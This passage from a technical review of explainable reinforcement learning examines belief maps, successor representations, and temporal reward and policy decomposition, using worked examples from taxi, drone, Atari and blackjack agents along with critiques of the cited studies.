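The proof that the map times the rewards always equals the Q-value uses this similarity. The two are equal at the start if both tables start at zero. If they are equal before an update, multiplying the second rule by the rewards turns $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ into $r$, $H(s,a)$ into $q(s,a)$ and $H(s',a^+)$ into $q(s',a^+)$, which gives the first rule. They are therefore still equal after that update and, by induction, after every later one.

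A task with two rooms shows this in numbers. The only move in room A leads to room B and earns nothing, and the only move in B earns 10 points and ends the run. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the entries for the move in A develop as follows:

| Runs completed | Q-value | Expected visits to A | Expected visits to B | Visits times rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
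| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Very many | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |

After two runs, the Q-value is far too low because the agent has learned to expect only a quarter of the visits it will make to B, as the map shows.

The proof requires that a given action in a given state always earns the same reward. If the reward is random, the map needs a separate entry for each possible result. The map should also start together with the Q-values, because a map added after training and filled from new runs will come to describe those runs, not the experience that produced the Q-values.

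### Why the guarantee fails for neural networks

In a table, an update changes one entry by exactly the intended amount. A neural network's predictions share weights, so an update for one state also changes the predictions for others. If separate networks learn the Q-values and the map, these side effects differ between them. The networks also start from random weights instead of zeros. The Q-values and the map would stay in agreement if both were weighted sums of the same fixed features and started from zero, but deep networks don't have this form.

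One can still check a learned map by multiplying it by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value. A mismatch reveals an error, but the map can be wrong even when the two agree. At the fork in the tree, for example, a map that shows only left turns and a map that shows only right turns both give 0.95. The check cannot detect any error in the entries for states without reward, because those entries do not affect the product. It also does not show whether a network holds such expectations internally.

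### An older relative

The belief map closely resembles the successor representation, which *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced for a different purpose, to help agents generalise better. Dayan argued that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them, so his representation describes each state by the discounted visits to the states that come after it. Later versions also depend on the first action, as the belief map does.

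An example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows how much these expected visit counts depend on the policy. In a small maze, an agent that moves at random is expected to visit a neighbouring state 5.97 times, after discounting, because it keeps returning there. Under the best policy, the count for that state is 1.0, and the counts decrease along the path to the goal.

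Yau and colleagues' contribution is to use such counts as an explanation and to tie them to the Q-values by learning both from the same updates.

### Blackjack after too few games

In blackjack, a player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21 and loses by going over, or "going bust". Yau and colleagues describe an agent that was trained on little data and stops drawing early. According to its belief map, it stops because it expects to go bust if it draws another card.

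A simulation would not reveal this. With a hand worth 13 and no ace, the next card takes the player over 21 about 38% of the time. Suppose the agent drew from such a hand three times during training and went bust each time, which has about a 6% chance. Its map for "draw" would then contain only busts, while rollouts from the same hand would show that most draws are safe. A developer could learn from the rollouts that the agent's choice may be poor, and from the map that a false expectation led to it.

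This difference between what the agent learned and what would actually happen is the main reason to prefer a map to a simulation. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called it a major assumption that the submitted paper had not made clear, and asked for evidence that it occurs in the real world. After the authors responded, the reviewer who had asked about simulation accepted that one could construct such cases, but wanted experiments showing that the difference matters in realistic settings. A card game with a small table of states isn't enough to show this. Agents trained on a fixed set of records, such as patient histories, seem more likely to have the problem, because they can't retry an action to correct errors in what they learned.

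Another reviewer asked how anyone could check that a map shows the agent's true intention, and suggested building a test agent whose intention is known in advance. The consistency proof partly addresses this concern for tabular methods. For neural networks, testing on such an agent would be much more informative than producing a map that looks plausible.

### Subtracting one map from another

Comparing the maps for two actions also gives a contrastive explanation. Subtracting the foil's map from the map for the agent's action gives positive numbers where the agent expects to be more often after its own action than after the foil, and negative numbers where it expects to be less often. Multiplying these differences by the rewards and adding up the results gives the difference between the two Q-values. The maps therefore split this difference by place instead of by kind of reward, as reward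 decomposition does.

In the taxi problem, Yau and colleagues subtracted one map from another and found two equally good routes. A user who saw only the equal Q-values might think that the choice of action made no difference to the taxi's path, or that the taxi would turn back after the first move. The difference map shows that the two actions lead to different routes. If the routes meet after the same number of steps, everything beyond the meeting point cancels, so the map shows only where they differ.

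The map for a foil, like a Q-value, reflects a change to the first action only, so a user who wanted to follow a different route throughout would still need a foil policy.

### The size of the map

A full belief map has an entry for every pair of present and future state-action combinations. The standard taxi problem has 25 squares, five places where the passenger can be and four destinations, which makes 500 states. With six actions per state, that gives 3,000 Q-values but 9 million entries in the map. Doubling the number of states would quadruple the number of entries.

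*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the belief map as a plug-in for value-based methods because it trains the same way they do. The map does use the same update rule, but it needs extra memory, which limits where it can be used. Towers and colleagues object that nobody has shown such splits by future state to work in complex environments, where people most need explanations.

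The usual remedy is to count features of states instead of the states themselves. *SR-Reward* (2025) explains that learning the successor representation directly becomes intractable as the number of states and actions grows, and instead uses "successor features", the expected discounted totals of a short list of features. Lin and colleagues built the same kind of prediction into their agents, using features that people had named. A network can also learn the features. In one method described in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the learned features must allow one network to predict the reward and another to reconstruct the state. Learned features save memory, but they may not correspond to anything a person could recognise.

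*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions* (Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, 2023) presents a method that trains an extra critic for each group of states the user defines. It can do this after the agent has finished training, using the agent's stored experience and Q-values. Each critic learns only from steps that led into its group, so it estimates what an action is worth if the next state is in that group. For later steps, it uses the original agent's Q-values. Otherwise, a critic for power cuts would value actions as if every later step also brought a power cut.

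They tested this on an agent that positions resources such as power-supply vehicles in three areas before possible outages, and report that a fairly small number of critics was enough. The user also needs the probability of each group. If an action is worth 10 when nothing goes wrong and −40 in an outage, and outages have a 10% chance, its Q-value is 5, but simply averaging the two critics would give −15. The method is also narrower than a belief map, because the critics separate the possible results of the next step but not the routes that follow.

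### Where, but not when

Ruggeri and colleagues object that belief maps and similar methods ignore time because they add up everything over an infinite future. Like a Q-value, each entry combines delay and probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to visit the state in two steps or has a 90% chance of visiting it in one step.

*BeJEPA* (2026), which uses the successor measure to train simulated humanoids, gives an exact account of how the timing disappears. Multiplying a map of future visits by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a probability distribution over where the agent will be at a random future moment, where the moment $k$ steps ahead has probability

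$$\Pr(K=k)=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^k$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, that moment is 19 steps away on average, but it may be now or a hundred steps from now. The map mixes all these moments.

The discount factor affects how people should read the pictures. Saulières explains that in the taxi example, coloured squares mark the taxi's expected positions, and a stronger colour means more confidence. That reading works if the discount factor is 1, the value in the paper's main text, and the taxi crosses each square at most once. But the supplement gives 0.9, and with that factor a square the taxi is certain to cross in ten steps has an entry of only 0.35, so it would look uncertain just because it is far away.

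If the environment and the policy are deterministic and the agent visits each state at most once, an entry $h$ corresponds to a delay of $\ln h/\ln\gamma$ steps. The drone's entry for the chest is 0.81 with a discount factor of 0.95, so the delay is four steps. Otherwise, a second map with another discount factor would help. With a factor of 0.9, the visit that is certain to happen in two steps and the 90% chance of a visit in one step both have an entry of 0.81. With a factor of 0.5, their entries are 0.25 and 0.45.

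Even then, the maps contain only averages for each state. If a robot has a 50% chance of visiting the charger and a 50% chance of visiting the workshop, it may visit both in half of its runs and neither in the rest, or exactly one of them every time. Someone who needs to distinguish these cases has to look at whole runs.

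## When rewards are expected

A Q-value adds up future rewards, just as a belief map adds up future visits, so neither shows when anything happens. Towers and colleagues, who devised the drone example, address this with temporal reward decomposition (TRD). The agent predicts the reward for each of the next $N$ steps separately and adds the predictions to get its Q-value.

### From one number to a list

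Like reward decomposition, TRD relies on the fact that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. This holds even when the terms depend on each other, as they do if the drone can reach the second coin only by way of the first. One can therefore take the first reward out of the Q-value, then the second reward out of what remains, and so on:

$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_0]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n\ge 1}\gamma^n r_n\Big]=\mathbb{E}[r_0]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_1]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n\ge 2}\gamma^n r_n\Big]=\cdots$$

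Every expectation here assumes that the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Doing this $N$ times gives

$$q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\underbrace{\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[r_n]}_{x_n}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n\ge N}\gamma^n r_n\Big]}_{x_N}$$

The number $N$ is the horizon. Each entry from $x_0$ to $x_{N-1}$ belongs to one future step. The last entry, $x_N$, is the tail, which contains everything beyond the horizon.

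With a horizon of five steps, the drone's tail is zero for both routes, and its lists are

$$\text{down: }[0,\;0.95,\;0.90,\;0.86,\;0.81]\qquad\text{up: }[0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;3.26]$$

The two lists add up to the Q-values of 3.52 and 3.26. Subtracting the second list from the first gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and −2.45. Flying down is ahead by 2.71 until the chest reduces its lead to 0.26. Dividing each entry in the original lists by its discount gives [0, 1, 1, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0, 0, 4], which shows that both routes yield 4 points and that the drone prefers the one that yields them sooner.

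The lists also distinguish a delay from a risk, which reward decomposition could not do. Suppose the drone either reaches the coins one step late, or reaches them on time with a 5% chance of getting nothing. Its list contains the same four numbers in both cases (0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.77), but they start one place later when the drone is late. Dividing by the discount gives four entries of 1 for the late coins and four entries of 0.95 for the risky coins.

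However, the list still combines a reward's size with its probability. A 50% chance of 8 points at the chest's distance gives the same list as a guaranteed 4 points at that distance.

### Learning the list

The list adds up to the Q-value but can't be recovered from it, so the agent has to learn the list itself. The network needs $N+1$ outputs for each action instead of one, so an agent with six actions and a horizon of 40 steps would have 246 outputs.

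Suppose the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. Let $a^+$ be the action in $s'$ whose list has the highest sum. The training targets for the list of $a$ in $s$ are then

$$y_0=r$$

$$y_i=\gamma\,x_{i-1}(s',a^+)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N-1$$

$$y_N=\gamma\,\big[x_{N-1}(s',a^+)+x_N(s',a^+)\big]$$

A reward that is two steps away from $s'$ is three steps away from $s$, so each prediction moves one place along the list and gets discounted once more. The reward just received fills the empty first place. At the other end, the last dated entry drops over the horizon and joins the tail. If the run ends at $s'$, every target except the first is zero. The network learns by reducing the squared error of each entry separately. (The formula in the paper numbers the entries up to $N+1$, which is one too many, but the code in its appendix handles them correctly.)

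Take the drone's route past the coins with a horizon of only three steps. The first move down earns nothing, and from the next state the drone expects a coin at once and three more after it:

| | Now | In 1 step | In 2 steps | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List in the next state | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| The same list, discounted once | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Target for the present state | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.67 |

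The targets add up to $r+\gamma\,q(s',a^+)$, the target an ordinary DQN uses for its single Q-value. TRD also specifies where in the list each part of the total belongs.

That extra information is essential. When Towers and colleagues added up the outputs and trained only on the sum, the network did not learn the right list, because any list with the correct sum has zero error. If the sum is too low, the error also pushes every output up by the same amount. Starting from zeros, five outputs trained this way would each end up at 0.70 for flying down and 0.65 for flying up. The drone would choose correctly, but the explanation would be that flying down gives slightly more reward at every step.

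#### Grouping steps

A longer horizon needs more outputs. Towers and colleagues limit the number by having each entry cover $w$ steps, so that $N$ entries reach $N\times w$ steps ahead. With two groups of two steps and a tail, the drone's lists become [0.95, 1.76, 0.81] for down and [0, 0, 3.26] for up. A horizon of 30 steps could use 30 entries of one step each or six entries of five steps each.

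Grouping steps makes the explanation less precise. The 1.76 in the first list could be two coins in a row, or a single larger reward at either step. Readers also can't divide out the discount exactly, because the steps in a group have different discounts.

Training also changes, so that the first target becomes the discounted sum of the next $w$ recorded rewards, and the remaining targets come from the state $w$ steps later, discounted by $\gamma^w$. The recorded rewards depend on what the agent did at the time, which may differ from what its current policy would do. This may partly explain why Towers and colleagues found single steps important for keeping the retrained agent's Q-values close to the original's.

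### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues tested TRD on the Atari games Space Invaders, Ms Pacman and Breakout (in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks). They started from trained DQN agents that other researchers had published, and used a method called QDagger to transfer each agent's skill to a new network with the longer output.

The new network trained for a million steps on the finished agent's recorded experience, then for four million steps on its own play. Throughout, an additional term in its training penalised it for choosing differently from the finished agent. A run took around seven hours on one graphics processor.

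They repeated every setting three times, with up to 25 single entries and with groups of up to six steps. All the agents came close to the originals' scores. Towers and colleagues had expected longer lists to need more training, but found no loss of performance. For the version with 25 entries, they report these scores:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained with TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 387 | 399 |
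| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained agents scored 3 to 13% higher, but these figures come from one training run per game, and the new networks had additional training. The results are good evidence that an agent can predict a list without playing worse, but weak evidence that doing so improves its play. Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because QDagger also has to run the original network.

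The results do not show that TRD would work as well when trained from scratch. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) reports worrying that training would be unstable with so many outputs, each learning from its neighbour's estimates. Towers believes that the stage with recorded experience kept the outputs from drifting apart, but an agent trained from scratch would not have that stage.

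### Reading the plots

For the explanations, Towers and colleagues retrained agents with 40 single entries, a longer list than they had used to compare settings. They divided out the discount and plotted the expected reward at each step.

In one Space Invaders state, the plot has peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead. A third reward is spread over steps 23 and 24, and a fourth over steps 30 to 40. The regular spacing makes sense because the player can shoot aliens only at intervals. Towers and colleagues interpret the widening peaks as falling confidence about exactly when each reward will come.

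A low peak can mean other things too. If the entries for steps 23 and 24 are 0.5 each, the agent may be certain to hit one alien but equally likely to do so at either step. Or it may have a 50% chance of scoring at both steps and a 50% chance of scoring at neither. The list gives the average reward for each step but doesn't show whether rewards at different steps occur together.

Towers and colleagues attribute the spread to randomness in the game and to the agent's occasional random actions. The second cause is doubtful, because the training targets always use the best action in the next state. The predictions should therefore describe an agent that never acts at random after its first move. The spread is more likely to come from randomness in the game, or from what the network has failed to learn.

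The predictions differ in other games. In Ms Pacman, the agent's predicted rewards are about three steps apart, and their peaks stay sharp until about 25 steps ahead. For a Seaquest state, the prediction has only a low hump centred on the fifth step. Towers and colleagues leave open whether more training would sharpen such predictions.

Towers and colleagues also made videos in which the plot changes as the game goes on. The peaks move towards the present like waves. The training rule produces this motion by design, since each entry is trained to match the neighbouring entry one step later. Even an agent that was wrong about the next 40 steps could therefore produce smooth waves, though Towers takes them as a sign that the agent clearly understands its future rewards. A better test is whether a reward arrives when a peak reaches the present. Towers and colleagues compared the sums of the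 lists with the original agents' Q-values, but they did not compare the individual predictions with the rewards that followed.

#### Firing now or waiting

Subtracting the list for the foil from the list for the agent's action gives a contrastive explanation that shows when the expected rewards differ. Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing in Seaquest, a submarine game. The difference has an early spike in favour of firing and a later spike in favour of waiting, after which the two lists are nearly the same. This probably means that an agent that waits will fire a moment later and collect the same reward after a short delay.

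The Q-values alone would be much less informative. If firing brings a reward of 1 in six steps and waiting brings it in nine, the Q-values differ by only 0.03 with a discount factor of 0.99. A user might conclude that both actions lead to the same events, or that the agent estimates little benefit from firing. The list contains two full-size spikes, which nearly cancel when added together.

As with a Q-value, the foil changes only the first action. The agent can fire after one idle step, so the lists were likely to converge.

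In two other examples, the actions differ in how much reward the agent expects to collect. In River Raid, a game about flying along a river, moving left instead of right raises a near-term expected reward from 0.2 to 0.8. In a Ms Pacman state, moving left takes the agent towards the dots, which it is confident of eating. If it moves right, the expected rewards stay around 0.5 or below at first. In both games, the expected rewards for the two actions slowly converge further into the future.

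The list also makes it possible to draw a saliency map for a single future reward instead of for the whole Q-value.

#### Turning the list into a sentence

These plots are hard to interpret without some knowledge of reinforcement learning, so Towers had the language model GPT-4o summarise each list in one sentence, and later tested the summaries on the public. Some summaries were accurate and easy to read, but the timing they gave was unreliable. For one Space Invaders list with a peak of 0.8, GPT-4o placed the peak two steps ahead, three steps ahead or at the next step, depending on which of three versions of the prompt it was given.

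The confusion may come partly from the prompt. One of its worked examples describes a reward in the fifth position of a list as coming "in 5 timesteps", although the first position represents the present step. Since the list is meant to show timing, a simple program that finds the peaks and fills in a sentence would be safer.

The prompts also tell the model to ignore values close to zero as noise. In the same Space Invaders list, the entries after the peak level off at 0.02 to 0.03. If an agent is certain to get one reward within 40 steps, and the reward is equally likely to come at any step, each entry should be 0.025. The flat part of the list may be noise, or it may represent about as much reward in total as the peak, and a plot of one state isn't enough to tell which.

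### When an expected reward is a probability

Towers and colleagues often read the height of a peak as the agent's confidence. If the reward at a step is either 1 or 0, its expected value equals the probability of getting it, so 0.8 means an 80% chance. If the reward is either 5 or 0, dividing the expected value by 5 gives the probability. If several reward sizes are possible, the expected value can't be converted to a probability this way, because an expected reward of 1 could be a certain 1 or a 10% chance of 10. If penalties are also possible, an expected reward of zero could mean that nothing will happen, or that a gain and a loss of the same size are equally likely.

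The Atari agents meet the condition only because DQN clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 and these games give no negative rewards. Clipping makes the plots easy to interpret but removes differences in reward size. Eating a ghost in Ms Pacman counts for no more than eating a dot, so the list shows how often the agent expects to score, not how many points it expects.

Even then, the entries are only a network's estimates. In one Breakout state, the predicted reward was 1.03, which can't be a probability. The published version of the paper acknowledges that its analysis of confidence applies only to all-or-nothing rewards. It suggests learning a probability distribution for the reward at each step, which would separate a reward's size from its probability but require a much larger output.

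### Beyond the horizon

The Atari agents have a discount factor of 0.99, so rewards far beyond the horizon still count for a lot. If the agent expects the same reward at every step, the tail's share of the Q-value is

$$\frac{\sum_{n\ge N}\gamma^n}{\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma^n}=\gamma^N$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $N=40$, about 67% of the total discount weight falls after the steps shown in the plots, which cover the remaining third. In Atari research, an agent usually acts once every four frames, at 60 frames per second, so 40 steps is less than three seconds of play.

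| Horizon in steps | Tail's share, $\gamma=0.95$ | Tail's share, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 230 | Almost 0 | 10% |

The actual share of the Q-value that comes from rewards beyond the horizon depends on when the agent expects rewards. It is smaller if the game is likely to end soon and larger if the agent has to wait for its first reward. If a Breakout agent expects a reward of 1 every 15 steps, starting 15 steps from now, and never expects to lose, its Q-value is about 6.1. The two rewards within the horizon account for only 1.6 of that.

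Ruggeri and colleagues, who split values over time in a similar way, bound the part left out. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the size of this tail is at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. For the Atari agents, the bound is about 67, far more than the rewards shown in any of the plots could add up to.

The tail matters less in a comparison if both actions soon lead to the same situation, as they probably do in the Seaquest example, but one has to check this. Suppose the chosen action is worth 0.3 less than the foil within the horizon and 0.5 more beyond it. The chosen action is better by 0.2 overall by the agent's estimates, but the foil would look better in a plot that omits the tail. The plots by Towers and colleagues show the 40 dated entries without the tail. Adding one bar for the difference between the tails would show how much of the decision the other bars leave unexplained.

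Grouping steps can reduce the share of the weight that falls beyond the horizon. Forty groups of six would cover 240 steps and leave about 9% of the weight beyond it. The tests with grouped steps went no further than 25 steps, so it isn't clear how accurate predictions that far ahead would be.

*Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) describes a way to split the whole future into parts with only a few outputs. The agent learns values for several discount factors, each looking about twice as far ahead as the last. The first part is the value for the smallest discount factor, and each later part is the difference between two neighbouring values. This leaves no tail, but the parts overlap. With discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds 0.35, 0.25 and 0.18 to the three parts. The parts can therefore distinguish near rewards from distant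 ones, but they don't show exactly when a reward is expected.

#### Rewards that come rarely

In chess, if the agent is rewarded only for winning, the list would contain only zeros until the last few moves, and the tail would hold the entire Q-value. The identity would still hold, but the list would explain nothing. Adding shaping rewards would put nonzero values in the list, but these would reflect the designer's hints, not the result of the game.

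Towers considers extending the list to about 100 steps, but expects errors in the many near-zero entries to obscure the few real rewards. Towers instead proposes a function that gives the share of the Q-value expected by any time, however distant, but hasn't built it yet.

### Which agent the list explains

An ordinary DQN has no list, so Towers and colleagues retrain it, which produces a new agent. If someone then uses the new agent in place of the old one, the explanation describes the agent in use. The new agent picks the action whose list entries have the highest sum, so the list also determines its choices. In this respect, TRD resembles embedded self-prediction, where the predictions are also part of the Q-value.

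Towers argues that the new agent can also be used to explain the old one, since it closely imitates it. This claim is weaker because the two agents, despite having similar scores and Q-values, may still choose different actions in the state that a user asks about, especially when two actions are almost equally good. If firing is better than waiting by 0.03, an error of 0.05 in the copy is enough to reverse the choice. One should at least check that both agents choose the same action in that state. Even if they do, two networks with the same Q-values can predict rewards at different times, because different lists of expected rewards can have the same sum.

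Kim and colleagues avoid retraining the agent in their system for the water tanks. They simulate the unchanged agent's most probable future and record the reward at each step. A language model rewrites the reward function so that it reports each kind of reward separately. This method requires a simulator, and it shows what would probably happen, not what the agent had learned to expect. A single run would also place the fourth reward in the Space Invaders example at one step, whereas the list spreads it over eleven.

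## When events are expected

Temporal reward decomposition predicts when an agent will receive rewards, but many questions about timing concern events that bring no reward of their own. A passenger may want to know when the taxi will reach them, and an operator when a robot will next need charging. Ruggeri and colleagues address such questions with temporal policy decomposition (TPD), which predicts the average of any outcome function at each future step after a given action. The outcome can be a reward, the fuel burned, or an event. An event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, so its average at a given step is the probability that it happens at that step.

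TPD trains its predictors for a fixed policy and leaves the agent unchanged, while temporal reward decomposition replaces the agent's network. Kim and colleagues nevertheless group both as methods that retrain the agent.

### Totals first, then steps

Let $o_n$ be the outcome $n$ steps from now. TPD first learns the expected total over the next $h$ steps, for every $h$ up to the horizon:

$$G_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{h-1}\gamma^n o_n\;\Big|\;s,\,a,\text{ then }\pi\Big]$$

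Two neighbouring totals differ by a single step, so subtracting one from the other isolates that step:

$$\mathbb{E}[o_n]=\frac{G_{n+1}(s,a)-G_n(s,a)}{\gamma^n}$$

With a discount factor of 1, the drone's totals over one to five steps are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 if it flies down to the coins, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 if it flies up to the chest. Subtracting each total from the next gives one point at each of the last four steps for the coins, and four points at the last step for the chest.

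The learning method comes from De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to make learning more stable, and pointed out that the subtraction also shows when rewards occur. Suppose the agent takes $a$ in $s$, observes the outcome $o$ and arrives in $s'$, where its policy would take $a'$. The target for each total is

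$$y_h=o+\gamma\,G_{h-1}(s',a')\qquad\text{with } G_0=0$$

The total over ten steps is the present outcome plus the total over nine steps from the next state. The total over zero steps is known exactly, so the one-step estimate is trained only on observed outcomes. Once that estimate is accurate, it provides a reliable target for the two-step estimate, and so on up to the horizon. An ordinary Q-value has no such starting point because it is trained on other estimates of the same infinite-horizon total.

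The number of estimates grows with the horizon. In the standard taxi problem, which has 3,000 state-action pairs, a horizon of 30 steps would require 90,000 estimates for each outcome. This is far fewer than the 9 million entries in a full belief map, but each new outcome needs its own set of estimates.

De Asis and colleagues also describe a version that reduces computation by learning only every $n$th total and filling the gaps with recorded rewards. For a horizon of 36 steps and $n=6$, it needs 11 operations per step of experience instead of 36. An explanation built this way could date events only to within six steps. The policy would also have to choose the same actions as those recorded in the gaps, or the method would need to correct for the difference.

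### Learning about actions the agent avoids

A contrastive explanation needs predictions for the foil, but a trained agent may never take that action. If it never does, recordings of its normal behaviour contain no examples of the foil. Examples can come instead from recordings of a human driver or of early training, when the agent was still experimenting.

TPD can use such recordings because its target takes only one step from them. What happens immediately after the taxi drives east depends on the environment, not on who chose to drive east. For everything later, the target uses the estimate for the action that the taxi's own policy would take next, rather than what the recorded driver did. A recording of a driver who turned east and then stopped for lunch can therefore help predict what the taxi would do after turning east, whereas averaging the recorded outcomes would include the lunch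 break in the prediction.

The recordings must still contain the foil in the state in question or, for a neural network, in similar states. They must also cover the states the policy would go through afterwards.

Errors in ordinary value estimates can compound without limit when an approximation, such as a neural network, learns from its own predictions using another policy's data. De Asis and colleagues tested their method on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem known to cause this even though every reward is zero. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, the estimates for a horizon of 100 steps swung at first, then consistently settled on the correct value of zero.

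The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. The proof assumes that the network can fit each target closely and keeps making enough progress. The intuitive argument assumes that different horizons share no weights. In Lunar Lander, De Asis and colleagues still let 64 horizons share most of a network, and training was steadier than with a DQN when neither method used a separate, slowly updated network for its targets.

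Their method for choosing actions does not suit explanations, because it gives each horizon its own best policy. Suppose the drone's chest is worth 5 points and the discount factor is 1. The best totals over one to five steps are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The first four come from the coin route and the last from the chest route. Subtracting consecutive totals to get the reward at each step gives 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which neither route produces. As with the parts in reward decomposition, every total has to come from the same policy.

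### Dividing out the discount

If the discount factor is below 1, dividing by $\gamma^n$ magnifies errors at distant steps. With a factor of 0.9, the discount at step 25 is 0.072, so dividing by it multiplies an error by about 14. An error of 0.03 in the difference would become 0.42, enough to make an impossible event look fairly likely. The errors of both totals carry into the difference and may add up. With a factor of 0.95, errors at step 25 are multiplied by only about 3.6.

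A discount factor of 1 avoids the division. Q-values over an infinite horizon usually need a smaller factor, because the sum may otherwise be infinite, but a sum over a fixed number of steps is always finite. Ruggeri and colleagues train their predictors with a factor of 1 and a horizon of 30 steps.

This works even if the agent learned with a different discount factor, because the predictors describe what a fixed policy leads to. To see how much each reward counted in the agent's values, one has to reapply the agent's own discount to each entry in the undiscounted sequence.

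Dividing by $\gamma^n$ magnifies only errors that do not shrink along with the discounted outcome. Neural networks can be expected to make such errors. If a discounted and an undiscounted table both start from zeros and learn from the same steps with the same policy, each discounted difference is exactly $\gamma^n$ times the undiscounted one, errors included, so dividing gives the same answer as training with a factor of 1. The choice between dividing and training with a factor of 1 therefore matters more for neural networks than for the small problem on which Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method.

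### A taxi with fuel and traffic

The test problem is a version of the taxi problem with limited fuel and traffic that delays the taxi with a probability of 0.1. Ruggeri and colleagues show that the agent uses a different strategy with 9 units of fuel than with 10.

A passenger can see such a switch in the predictions for separate events. If the new plan includes a stop for fuel, the probability of refuelling rises at particular steps and the expected drop-off moves later, so the passenger learns why the trip is delayed and by roughly how long.

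Ruggeri and colleagues also compare driving south with driving east. As a simplified example, suppose the taxi needs eight moves to reach the passenger if it starts south, and ten if it starts east, because it then has to come back. Each attempted move has a 0.1 chance of failing because of traffic, which delays the taxi by one step.

| Steps taken | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
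| South: arrives at exactly this step | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| South: has arrived by this step | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| East: arrives at exactly this step | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| East: has arrived by this step | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The taxi is certain to arrive eventually, but no entry for an exact step exceeds 0.43 because the arrival time is uncertain. For south, the single most likely run would show the taxi arriving after eight steps, although it has a 57% chance of taking longer.

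The average arrival times differ by only about two steps, but the chances of picking up a passenger within a ten-step deadline are 93% and 35%.

#### Checking the predictions

The taxi problem is small enough to store every prediction in a table and to calculate the exact values for comparison. Ruggeri and colleagues found small errors on average, but for the outcome "move", the largest error was 0.28 for actions that the policy chose and 0.78 for other actions.

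For an event that either happens or doesn't, an error of 0.78 could make a near certainty look improbable. The gap probably exists because the training data contained fewer examples of the unchosen actions and what follows them, and these are the actions that a "why not?" question is about. A low average error over all states also doesn't show that the prediction for one foil in one state is accurate, so a practical tool should at least show how often the foil occurred in the data.

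This exact check is a good test of the method, and few other explanation methods have been checked this way. But a table avoids the approximation errors of neural networks, so the results don't show how well TPD would work for an agent that takes camera images as input.

### How often and how soon

Even exact probabilities for each step may not answer the question "when?". Suppose a robot visits its charger with a probability of 0.5 at step 3 and 0.5 at step 7, and never at other steps. At least three kinds of behaviour fit these numbers:

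| Behaviour | No visit | One visit | Two visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either step 3 or step 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each visit independent of the other | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both visits or neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The expected number of visits is 1 in every row, but the probability that the robot recharges at all before step 8 is 1, 0.75 or 0.5, depending on the row. An operator may need to know that probability, but TPD's predictions would be the same in all three cases.

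The entries limit the probability that an event happens at least once, which is no lower than the largest entry and no higher than their sum, or 1 if the sum is larger. These limits can be far apart. If an event has a probability of 0.05 at each of ten steps, its probability of happening at least once could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5.

The difficulty disappears if the event can happen only once, for example because it ends the episode. Each entry is then the probability that the event happens at that step. These possibilities are mutually exclusive, so adding the entries up to a given step gives the probability that the event has happened by then. Dropping off the passenger normally ends an episode of the taxi problem, so TPD directly shows when it is likely to happen. Refuelling may happen several times, so the difficulty remains.

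### Predicting the first occurrence

For an event that can recur, the time of the first occurrence needs its own prediction. Let $e_0$ be 1 if the event happens at the present step and 0 otherwise, and let $f_n(s,a)$ be the probability that it first happens $n$ steps from now. Then

$$f_0(s,a)=\Pr(e_0=1\mid s,a)$$

$$f_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-e_0)\,f_{n-1}(s',a')\;\big|\;s,a\big]\quad\text{for } n\ge 1$$

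where $a'$ is again the policy's action in the next state. The factor $1-e_0$ stops the count once the event has happened. Without it, the same rule gives the ordinary probability for each step. The probability that the event happens within $h$ steps, $F_h$, has an equally simple target:

$$y_h=e_0+(1-e_0)\,F_{h-1}(s',a')\qquad\text{with } F_0=0$$

Like TPD, this rule needs only single recorded steps, so it can also learn about foils from another policy's data.

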